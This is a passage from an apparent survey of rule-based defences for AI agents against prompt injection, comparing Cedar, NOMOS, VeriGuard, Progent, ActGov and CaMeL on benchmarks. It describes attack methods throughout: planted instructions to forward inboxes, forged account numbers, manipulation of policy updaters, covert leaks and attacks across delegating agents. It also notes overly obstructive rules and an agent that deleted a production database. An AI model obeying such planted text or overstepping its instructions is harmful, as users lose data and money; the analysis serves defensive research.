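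The replay could also make the rules look more obstructive than they are. After a denial, a live agent could ask the user for the missing confirmation and try again, as Hong's agents did after an error message, but the actions in a recording are fixed. An experiment with a live agent would settle the question, but Mondl and colleagues state that they evaluated coverage, not utility. They do warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch protection off entirely.

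The paper says that 49 runs of the hostile tasks got past Hong's checks, and that Cedar then blocked 42 of them. Those 49 are all the recorded runs in that row. Hong's checks refuse individual calls and let the run continue, so a recorded run doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

### The rules that did most of the blocking

The paper's appendix lists every rule and how often it fired. The two most frequent rules fired 416 times each, and both check the same flag. One enforces a clause that requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before a write, and the other a clause that requires confirmation of the exact content of the write. Cedar denies any write that lacks the flag, which probably explains why it blocked nearly every run with a write attempt.

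A separate program sets the flag when the agent has restated the patient's details and the user's last message contains a confirmation. The program doesn't check whether the user saw what the agent was about to write. Confirming the right patient therefore also allows a drug order the user has never read, which the second clause is meant to prevent. The paper doesn't break down the 416 denials, so it isn't clear how often agents failed to ask and how often the program failed to recognize a valid confirmation.

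The next most frequent rule fired 346 times. It requires the agent to stop after a tool error, report it and propose safe next steps. The Cedar version bans every tool call, including reads, while the last tool result is an error. Taken literally, the rule forbids the corrected retry that Hong and colleagues credit for their gain in completed tasks.

Another rule, which fired 280 times, requires any priority given on a service request to be "stat", the medical term for immediately. The rule came from Hong's server code and, according to a comment beside it, reflects the benchmark's data and does not follow from the policy. A separate rule enforces the policy's ban on urgent priority when the user has not asked for it. Together, the two rules block a routine request whether the agent labels it "routine", which is correct, or "stat". The agent can proceed only by leaving the priority blank.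 A check for contradictions would not find this problem, because some requests satisfy both rules.

The paper also says that Cedar cannot block a run without a write attempt, but its figures imply that Cedar blocked 94 of 216 such runs with the eight functions. Two likely causes are the ban on calls after an error and a rule against requesting more than 50 records at once, which fired 139 times. The written policy just says to retrieve what is needed, and the limit of 50 first appears in the Cedar rules.

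### Testing the rules before an agent meets them

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), of the company Corners, studied how often model-drafted rules are defective. Their compiler, also called NOMOS, turns a written policy into a gate on tool calls. In one draft, a clause about authenticating the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the login, until the user had logged in. As a result, no conversation could start. Another draft required the user's confirmation before eight read-only tools, including the one that checks a flight's status.

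These rules have valid syntax and don't contradict each other, so NOMOS tests for more specific faults. An ordinary program checks whether a rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it, whether it reads an argument that its tool doesn't have, and whether a rule meant for writes also covers reads. These checks repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the drafts for an airline policy and 13 per cent for a retail one. Only 10 of 79 airline drafts and 5 of 53 retail drafts passed all the compiler's steps. A larger, frontier model also made such mistakes when used as the drafter, with 6 of its 91 candidates relying on an argument that didn't exist.

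A rule can pass all these checks and still obstruct legitimate work. NOMOS therefore replays its rules over recordings, as Mondl and colleagues did, but uses runs in which an unprotected agent completed its task. A rule that refuses many calls in those runs is probably wrong. During development, this test exposed a rule that refused 95.9 per cent of such calls to one tool. The test flags rules at a refusal rate of 90 per cent, which is lenient. One rule in the final sets refused five of the six successful calls to its tool and was not flagged.

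At run time, the gate keeps a record of facts taken only from real tool results and the user's messages. The agent's claim that the customer has confirmed doesn't change the record. This closes the gap in Hong's ticket example, where the check relies on a customer number the agent supplies.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate with live agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent in the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in the retail tasks. Yu and colleagues counted violations against a separate reference version of the policy, so the gate could have scored badly, which was not possible in the test where Hong reported zeros. The airline agent made 116 state-changing calls with the gate and 353 without it, but its task success did not fall.

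They also ran AgentDojo's banking attacks, which succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time against the unprotected agent and never in 288 attempts behind the gate. The most important rule allows payments only to people whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. It stops the fake invoice with the attacker's account number, but it also stops AgentDojo's legitimate bill, because that account number appears only in the bill file. Without attacks, the agent completed 79.2 per cent of tasks unprotected and 70.8 per cent behind the gate, though with only 16 tasks the difference may be due to chance. In 8 of the 288 attempts, the agent sent the payment that the attacker had requested to someone already in the account's history. The policy permits this and the benchmark doesn't count it as a successful attack, but the customer still loses the money.

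### Proved code with a model in front of it

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, describes a more involved way to check drafted rules. A model writes the policy as a Python function, along with a formal statement of what must be true before and after the function runs. A validation step looks for ambiguities in the user's request and either asks the user about them or picks the most plausible reading. The system then generates and runs test cases. Finally, a verification program tries to prove that the function meets its formal statement. If the proof fails, the system returns the failure to the model as an error to fix.

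The proof covers the function but not its inputs. At run time, another model reads the agent's text and extracts the arguments, such as the recipients of an email. In the example in VeriGuard's prompt for this step, the text names one recipient without giving her address, but the extraction returns an address for her anyway. A proved function would then apply the policy correctly, but to an invented address. Hostile text in the agent's data could also influence the extraction. NOMOS and Cedar avoid this weakness because they take the arguments directly from the tool call.

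Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on access control for intensive-care databases, where each user role may see only certain records. It made the right decision in every case, compared with 81 per cent for hard-coded rules from earlier work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the average attack success rate on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, from about 52 per cent to zero.

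The formal proof's contribution is less clear. When the researchers added the components one at a time, attack success had already reached zero before the proof step. A plain judging model, which received the same information and wrote no code, also stopped every attack. VeriGuard completed more tasks than the judge, 63.3 per cent against 40.2, but this advantage depended on how it responded to a violation. When it simply blocked the offending action, it completed 38.1 per cent of tasks, slightly fewer than the judge. It reached 63.3 per cent when it stopped the suspicious tool call, told the agent which policy it had broken and asked for a new plan. As in Hong's experiment, an informative refusal seems to have helped the agent finish its work.

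### Rules that need judgement

To decide which rules belong in code, Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, sorts policies by how precisely the rule is defined and how firmly the mechanism enforces it. A list of forbidden words is precise, and a program can enforce it with certainty. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy, so a model has to judge each case and will sometimes be wrong. Baracaldo accepts this fallible judgment for fuzzy rules but objects to leaving precise ones in a prompt, which the paper calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. One example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

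For some of the medical rules, it is easy to decide whether they belong in code. The requirement that every new entry refer to a patient is precise, so it does, but a model or a person has to judge whether the tone is neutral. Mondl and colleagues left out four whole sections of the policy because those sections cover topics such as how the agent presents itself and frames clinical reasoning.

The difficult rules are the ones in between. For these, the Cedar set often replaces a fuzzy requirement with something a program can measure:

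| Written requirement | What the program checks | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use patient data only for patient care | Any purpose stated in the call is "patient care" | The agent writes the purpose |
| Confirm allergies before ordering medication | An earlier user message contains a term such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none" | The word may have been about something else |
| Mark a request urgent only if the user said so | A user message contains a phrase such as "rush" or "right away" | "No rush" could count as urgent |

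The judgement in each of these checks is made by the program that searches the conversation for words, which Cedar's analysis tools don't examine. Enforcement is therefore less firm than it looks, even though the Cedar engine handles each check the same way every time. A critic that read the conversation might apply the allergy rule better than a word search does. For the purpose rule, it could at least compare the stated purpose with the user's request.

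*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) uses a critic model to enforce the whole policy. One model reads an application's design documents and code and extracts rules about which inputs and outputs are acceptable. A second model checks the rules, and the system turns them into instructions and examples for a judging model, which labels each input or output as acceptable or not. The software then allows it, blocks it or raises an alert. Kholkar and Ahuja call this policy-as-code for agents, but a model acting as a critic with written rules makes every decision.

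Kholkar and Ahuja tested it on two internal business applications, one for human resources and one for security operations, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs each. GPT-4o labelled 68 to 73 per cent correctly. They consider this useful as a first line of defence that flags unclear cases for people to review. They don't report the miss rate separately from the false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many attacks the judge let through.

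Extracting the rules was harder than applying them. Security engineers wrote a reference policy for each application, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53 per cent of the rules in the human resources policy and 19 per cent in the security operations policy. The other models found fewer than one in five. Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Security engineers reviewed the generated policies before deployment and approved both after minimal changes.

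## Progent: permissions written for each task and checked by a solver

The refund limit and the medical-records rules stay the same whatever the user asks for. Fixed rules work badly for a personal assistant, whose tasks vary much more. If the user wants to email Alice an update, the assistant needs `send_email`. Summarizing unread messages doesn't require that function, and a planted instruction could get the assistant to send data out with it. A fixed policy must either allow `send_email` for both tasks, which leaves the summary exposed to this attack, or block it for both, which prevents the update.

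*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing a new policy for each task. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. An attacker may have written some of the text this model reads, so an SMT solver compares each revision with the policy it would replace. A revision that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, but one that adds any needs approval. The solver check appears in the current version of the paper, from May 2026. Some of the most detailed measurements come from an earlier version, in which the model's revisions took effect directly.

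### One task, five policies

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". At that point nobody has told the agent what the actions are.

| Policy | What the agent may do | Why the policy changed | How the change took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Search for emails with that sender and subject | Drafted from the user's request | First policy |
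| P2 | Also read emails, look up the user's Slack details and send Slack messages | The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Expansion, after approval |
| P3 | As P2, but send Slack messages only to `alice` | The lookup returned the user's Slack name | Narrowing, automatic |
| P4 | Same as P3 | No accepted change, although the emails contain a planted instruction | None needed |
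| P5 | Same as P4 | No change | None needed |

The agent reads the 20 most recent emails under P3, and one of them contains the planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent obeys and calls `send_email`, but P4 has no rule that allows this function, so Progent denies the call by default and returns an error explaining why. The agent then continues with the user's task and posts the summary to Slack, which P5 allows.

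The updater, the model that revises the policy, also has the hostile email in its input. If it detects the attack, it proposes no change. If it doesn't and proposes adding `send_email`, the solver flags the change as an expansion, which the approver can refuse. If the updater proposes no change or the approver refuses, P4 equals P3 and the call fails. If the approver accepts, P4 allows the call, which sends the inbox to the attacker.

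The approver's decision is harder than the example suggests, because the legitimate expansion to P2 also came from an email. The solver can determine that both proposals add permissions, but it has no information about which one serves the user.

### How the solver sorts updates

Each Progent rule covers one tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. A condition can require an exact value, require text that matches a pattern, or accept anything. Under P3, the agent can call `read_emails` only with `recent=20`. It can call `send_slack_msg` only with `to=alice`, but the message body can be anything.

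In the earlier version of the paper, each rule also has a priority. The engine checks a tool's rules from highest to lowest priority, taking forbid rules first when priorities are equal, and applies the first one that matches. An allow rule can therefore override a forbid rule with a lower priority, which cannot happen in Cedar.

Each policy P defines a set of allowed calls, A(P). When the updater proposes replacing P with P′, the solver looks for a counterexample, which is a call that P′ allows and P refuses, much as Cedar's comparison tool does. If none exists, then A(P′) ⊆ A(P) and the update is a narrowing. For the step from P2 to P3, a counterexample would be a Slack message to `alice` that P2 refuses, but there is none because P2 doesn't restrict the recipient. For a proposal that adds `send_email`, any email the new rule allows is a counterexample.

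Some updates remove allowed calls and add others. For example, if the updater replaces `to=alice` with `to=bob`, neither the old nor the new set of allowed calls contains the other. The paper's overview defines an expansion as an update whose new set contains all the old calls and more, and treats every other update as a narrowing, so this swap would go through without approval. The paper's detailed definition is stricter and treats an update as an expansion whenever the new set isn't contained in the old one. Progent's guarantee needs the stricter definition, since otherwise an attacker could get the permitted recipient replaced without anyone's approval.

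### What the guarantee covers

Shi and colleagues call the resulting property *monotonic confinement*. Without approval, the set of calls the agent may make can only shrink or stay the same. Each unapproved update produces a subset of the previous set, so after any number of updates, every allowed call was already in the last approved policy, or in P1 if nobody has approved anything. This holds even if the attacker controls everything the updater writes.

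The argument assumes that every tool call passes through the enforcement point, that the solver's version of the rules matches what the engine enforces, and that the attacker can't edit the stored policy or answer for the approver. It doesn't assume that any model behaves well, but Progent does treat the user's request as trustworthy, because P1 is drafted from it.

Monotonic confinement is useful only if the first policy grants few permissions. If that policy allows payments to anyone, every later policy can allow them too. The property also doesn't ensure that the updater makes helpful narrowings. An attacker who persuades the updater to leave P2 unchanged keeps Slack open to any recipient. The attacker could also persuade it to remove permissions the task needs. The solver would classify that change as a narrowing and apply it, so the user's task would fail, though no data would leak.

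*Ajar* (2026) measured how much the narrowing contributes by comparing Progent with a version that never updates its first policy. When Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the policies, the score for unneeded privilege was 0.103 with updates and 0.161 without them, or 56 per cent higher. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, freezing the policy raised the score by about a quarter. Updating only slightly reduced the number of cases in which Sonnet 5's policies granted everything needed, from 72 to 70 of 92. With or without updates, the policy lacked a needed permission in more than a fifth of cases.

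### Results on two benchmarks

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent kept its utility. The main experiments used GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks in the travel workplace that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, reasoning that an attacker who controls a listing can change its contents. The 1.0 per cent figure therefore excludes a kind of attack that Progent isn't designed to stop. They also corrected the scores for one Slack attack by hand, because AgentDojo counts the attempted call as a success even if the defence blocks it.

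The other benchmark, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), collects several types of attack and defence across different scenarios. In the setting used to test Progent, the attacker can plant instructions and add one malicious tool to the agent's toolset, and succeeds if the agent calls that tool. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent and again maintained utility.

In the earlier version of the paper, policies written entirely by a model still let 7.3 per cent of attacks through on this benchmark, mostly because the malicious tool had a name and description close to those of a real one and seemed relevant to the task. When developers listed the trusted tools by hand, the rate was zero, because the list excludes any tool an attacker adds. Listing tools by hand is therefore a practical recommendation for developers who know which tools belong to the application.

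Drafting and updating policies took most of the time in the earlier version's tests on AgentDojo. The average task took 13.25 seconds: 4.5 for the agent itself, 1.55 for drafting the first policy, and 7.2 for updating it. Checking tool calls against the rules took only 0.002 seconds.

### Who approves an expansion

Developers can set Progent to deny every expansion, send each one to a person, or approve them all. Denying every expansion would have stopped the to-do task at P1, after the agent had found the list but before it had done anything on it.

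An experiment in the earlier version gives a rough idea of the trade-off by comparing fixed policies with policies that took every update the model proposed, which amounts to approving all expansions. With GPT-4o writing the policies, updates raised the Slack agent's utility without attacks from 61.9 to 90.5 per cent. They also reduced attack success from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent across AgentDojo and from 9.7 to 2.8 per cent in banking, where the first drafts were often too broad and the updates tightened them. With weaker policy writers (GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and two open models), updates barely improved utility and let substantially more attacks succeed. The fixed policies in this test allowed no updates at all, whereas Progent's deny-all setting still applies updates that narrow permissions.

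In the setting where a person decides, Shi and colleagues assume a user with strong security awareness, who never allows payments to unrestricted recipients and rejects any attempt to add a malicious address. Real users often won't know whether an address is malicious, and they get approval fatigue if asked often enough.

It is uncertain how often users would be asked to approve updates. On AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the burden on users is low. But one task can trigger several updates. If each task triggered three, each with an independent 6 per cent chance of needing approval, about one task in six would interrupt the user.

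Expansions are also rarer in AgentDojo than they might be elsewhere. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counted only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after seeing what the tools return. For the rest, a model can work out the necessary calls from the request. The to-do email that Shi and colleagues use to motivate their design is therefore unlike most of the tasks they tested it on.

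### The updater as a target

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, March 2026) criticised Progent because hostile tool results could lead the updater to relax the policy. The criticism concerned the earlier version, which had a partial safeguard. Before each update, a separate prompt asked a model whether an update was needed. That prompt left out the tool's result, so the attacker's text could not influence the answer. If the answer was yes, however, the next prompt included the result, and the defence depended on the model ignoring any instructions in it. The paper recommended that a separate model, isolated from the agent's own, judge each update.

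The current version uses a solver there instead. This answers the criticism about silent loosening, because a manipulated updater can no longer add a permission by itself. The approver still has to decide whether to grant the permission, and if the developer has chosen automatic approval, the updater's proposal takes effect as it did before.

Shi and colleagues tested this weak configuration with three adaptive attacks that aimed to get the attacker's tools added to the policy. They approved every update automatically to simulate a user who always makes the risky choice. One attack used an automated search for effective wordings. Shi and colleagues report that the attacks raised success rates only marginally. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, give the reported range as roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent.

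Those low rates are weak evidence about the solver, since with automatic approval its verdict changes nothing. They mostly show that GPT-4o, as updater and as agent, resisted these particular texts. The earlier version also called its increases marginal, but its averages hid larger effects. One attack on the updater raised the attack success rate in banking from 2.8 to 12.5 per cent, and another raised it in travel from 5.7 to 10.0 per cent.

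Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces, ran everything three times and allowed Progent to widen its policies. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a necessary and already authorised part of the task.

| Condition | Attack success | Utility under attack |
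|---|---:|---:|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

An attack tailored to the defence succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording, meant to look harmless to the updater, also made the agent less likely to follow it, so the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. One of the three workplaces had no successful attacks even without Progent, which lowers every average in the table. The study has not been peer-reviewed, and its authors work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

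The fall in utility is clearer evidence than the attack figures. With Progent, this agent completed two-fifths fewer tasks under attack and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model seems to write poor permissions, which agrees with what Shi and colleagues found for their weaker policy writers.

### Attacks that need no new permission

Even a perfect approver can't stop an attack that stays within the policy. Under P3, the agent may post any text to the user's Slack. A planted email could get it to include a false statement in the summary, such as that a supplier has changed its bank account. Progent would allow the post because the recipient is correct and the rule matches, and the user may act on it. Shi and colleagues say Progent's scope excludes attacks on the agent's text output and attacks that need only the permissions the task requires.

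Automatic narrowing can work in the attacker's favour. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the first policy allows payment to any account because the request doesn't name one. The agent reads the bill, and the updater limits payments to the account number in it. If an attacker has replaced that number with their own, the solver correctly reports a narrowing, and Progent applies a policy that allows payments only to the attacker.

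Progent's weakness is that its rules refer only to a tool's name and arguments. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, so it can't distinguish an account number the user typed from one copied from a stranger's file. NOMOS's payment rule would block payment of both AgentDojo's honest bill and a forged one, whereas Progent would allow both payments.

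### Longer tasks and larger toolsets

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test defences on work that can't be planned in advance. It has 60 user tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, which are paired with attacks to make 560 test cases. On average a task takes about 7 steps with 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo and a single step with 3 tools in Agent Security Bench. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. A defence that ignores all outside instructions will therefore fail the task.

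Progent's utility drops sharply under these conditions. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of assigning accurate permissions across a large toolset. The policy writer must make another decision for each extra tool while it still has little information about the task, and one missing permission can stop the work.

### ActGov: rules checked before deployment

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) also has a model draft rules and a solver check them, but finishes both before the agent starts. The model proposes general rules based on the tool descriptions and examples of normal tasks and successful attacks. The solver checks the whole set, and an administrator reviews it. The rules then stay frozen, and no solver runs while the agent works.

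Progent's solver compares each new policy with the previous one, so it can't detect when the first policy is too loose. ActGov's solver instead checks the rules against written safety assertions, for example that untrusted content must never determine an outgoing message. If it finds a case where the rules would allow a violation, the model has to revise them before ActGov deploys them.

This search is feasible because ActGov describes each situation with a fixed list of facts, each with a limited number of possible values. Ordinary code fills in facts such as whether the task permits a tool or whether an earlier request for approval is still open. A language model fills in facts that require reading, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A rule can use that last fact to require further confirmation before the agent pays an account number found in a file. Progent's rules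 can't express this requirement.

As in VeriGuard, the proof doesn't cover the inputs, and a model supplies some of them by reading text the attacker may have written. Choosing from a short list of values leaves the model less room for error than writing a policy, but a wrong label can still turn a denial into a permission. The experiments did not test an attack on this labelling step.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two systems on AgentDyn with four agent models. Utility here is measured without attacks.

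| Agent model | Utility: no defence | Utility: Progent | Utility: ActGov | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Progent | Attack success: ActGov |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 15.0% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 20.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 21.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 3.3% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

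With DeepSeek-v4-pro, Progent prevented about 7 successful attacks per 100 attempts but lost 55 of every 100 tasks. Few developers would accept that trade, especially as the unprotected agents already resisted most of these attacks. Progent and ActGov were closer on AgentDojo. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, Progent completed 81.6 per cent of tasks and ActGov 75.5 per cent. With the other three models, Progent completed fewer tasks than ActGov, by 6 to 22 percentage points. Progent let through at most 0.8 per cent of attacks, and ActGov let through none.

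ActGov had an advantage in this comparison because its rules were developed on half of the same benchmark, with ten rounds of refinement by GPT-5.5 and human review. Progent wrote its policies for each task without this preparation. Zhang and colleagues split the benchmark by pairs of user task and attack, so the same user task can appear in both halves, and the AgentDyn utility figures are consistent with a test on all 60 tasks. In describing Progent, they also don't say which approver setting they used, and that setting could change its utility considerably.

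When ActGov's rules were developed on one benchmark and tested on the other, no attack succeeded in either direction, but the agent could do very little. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, rules developed on AgentDojo cut utility on AgentDyn to 10.0 per cent, less than half of Progent's utility with the same model, and rules developed on AgentDyn cut utility on AgentDojo to 22.4 per cent. A company whose tools and tasks rarely change could prepare rules as ActGov does and review them once. If an assistant keeps receiving new tools, somebody would have to repeat the preparation each time or accept that the assistant refuses most of the new work.

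## CaMeL and Tether: rules about where data came from

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The assistant reads the notes and calls `send_email` with an address and an attachment. A Cedar or Progent rule can compare the address with a list of approved ones, but it can't check whether a colleague or an attacker put the address in the notes.

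To tell the two apart, an application has to record where each value came from and keep that record with the value as the agent extracts, combines and copies it. Computer scientists call this *information-flow control* and have studied it since the 1970s. Google DeepMind researchers and their collaborators have built two systems that apply it to agents. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), labels the values in a program that the agent's model writes. Tether labels the files on a computer where an agent runs commands.

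### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL extends a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The assistant has two models. The *privileged model* can call tools but never reads outside text. The *quarantined model* reads emails and files but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarizes an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can use that name to have the software display the summary, without reading the summary itself. If an email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything.

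This separation doesn't protect Bob's document. The quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the notes, and planted text can get it to return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document exactly as planned, to the wrong person. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues with finding this flaw in his design. CaMeL closes it in four steps:

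1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It knows which tools exist but has not read the notes.
2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. When a line needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for a value of a set type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its *sources* and its *readers*, the people who may see it. It also tracks which values each new value depends on, so an address extracted from untrusted notes is untrusted too.
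4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that a developer wrote for that tool. The function inspects the arguments and their labels, then returns allow or deny.

For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
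document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a sixth line, so an instruction to forward the inbox has no effect. The attacker can still change the values of `address` and `title`, and the same five lines will then send Bob's document to a stranger or send Bob a document he shouldn't have.

A policy on `send_email` could require a trusted recipient, such as an address the user typed. Here the address comes from notes that other people can edit, so CaMeL refuses the call or asks the user to approve the address. It does the same even if the notes contain Bob's real address.

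Another policy could use the readers label and allow the email only if the recipient may already read the attachment. If somebody has shared the document with Bob, the policy allows an email to his real address and blocks one to the attacker's, without asking the user. It also stops the program from sending Bob the salary list, unless he may already read it. But if nobody has shared the document with Bob yet, the policy blocks the legitimate email.

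The labels can depend on facts that emerge only while the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar event, which the user and the invitees may read. Its description is trustworthy only if the user wrote it.

### What the policies stop and what they cost

Much of CaMeL's protection on AgentDojo comes from the fixed program alone. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted the 144 pairs of task and attack in the banking workplace. In 97 pairs, the attack needs an action that a program for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment during a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the honest program could also serve the attacker. Garby and colleagues then ran CaMeL on these pairs with its policies off and on:

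| Policies | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The attack totals differ because some runs didn't finish. The 48 ordinary runs cover only 16 tasks, three times each, so the exact drop in utility is uncertain.

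Nikolaou and colleagues found a similar level of utility when they ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo user tasks, with policies on and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, including 6 of the 16 in banking, the same 37.5 per cent that Garby and colleagues measured. The model wrote a program that didn't do what the user wanted for 22 tasks, and the policies blocked most of the remaining 26.

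Like NOMOS's payment rule, a policy that demands a trusted recipient blocks AgentDojo's bill, whether it is honest or forged.

The benchmark understates the value of the policies, which lowered utility by about 30 points and stopped fewer than one attack in a hundred. Most of its attacks ask for an extra action, which the fixed program already prevents. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to change a value such as the account number, and only the policies defend against that.

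Evidence on adaptive attacks is limited. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated attacks against several defences, and almost all the success rates against CaMeL and a defence called DRIFT were below 5 per cent. But the generated attacks may not be very strong. They succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 50.4 per cent for the fixed set of attacks.

Because the model has to write the fixed program before seeing any data, a developer must document the exact format of every tool's output in advance, or the program won't be able to parse it. Some requests can't be planned in advance at all, such as the to-do email in Progent's example, where the agent has to read Alice's list before it can know which tools it needs.

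AgentDojo has a similar banking task, in which the model must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby's runs without policies, the model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool so that the file's contents could determine the actions, which meant the attacker could choose them too.

Running two models also requires more calls. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) use GPT-4's response times to estimate that a task in which the quarantined model reads ten emails could take over ten seconds. The quarantined model's work is easier than planning, so developers can use a smaller, cheaper model, possibly one that runs on the user's own machine.

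### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program or send a value anywhere the policies forbid, provided that the user's request is honest, the labels are correct and every tool has a suitable policy. Untrusted text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program pays a bill only when it is overdue, a false due date can trigger the payment.

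Untrusted text can also put false statements into an answer. If the user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a fake review can mislead the quarantined model, and no policy would stop the user from seeing the summary. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, add that a summary could include a planted instruction that the reader might follow.

According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks that the labels cannot prevent succeeded in the CaMeL paper's evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment, and a document contained an instruction to make it. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which AgentDojo counted as a success for the attacker.

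A program can also reveal a secret without passing it to a tool. In an example from Tallam and Miller, the number of times a loop fetches a web page equals a secret number, so whoever runs the website can learn the secret by counting visits. Whether an error message appears or how long a step takes can also leak information.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the label tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. If a secret value causes the program to skip an assignment, the variable can keep its public label even though its content now depends on the secret. When a program fails, a retry loop outside the labelled interpreter starts another attempt, and each attempt can leak one bit by revealing whether a policy blocked it. Inserting an untrusted value into text could also make the result count as trusted. The attacker doesn't write the program and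 so depends on it containing a suitable pattern, but programs that compose messages routinely insert values into text.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL burdens people with writing and maintaining policies and answering approval requests. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policy functions, and recommend a declarative language such as Rego. They also suggest asking for approval only when an action changes something, with stricter checks for irreversible actions, but they didn't test either idea on CaMeL. Willison warns of approval fatigue and writes that, after two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully figured out AWS's permission system.

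### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's separation can fail when one agent delegates work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three CaMeL agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, an orchestrator summarized them, and a notification agent was supposed to send the message. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

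The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs correctly. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its written request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treats these requests as coming from its user. That model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider, even though CaMeL protected each agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, a version in which each request has an instruction and a separate set of values that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels, so the receiving agent's policies still apply.

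Ordinary CaMeL and multi-CaMeL were both tested on AgentDojo, with its tools divided among specialised agents. The tests used five models, 949 attack cases per model and no policies. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with ordinary CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so its results cannot show whether either version prevents attacks. The attacks were not adapted to the new protocol.

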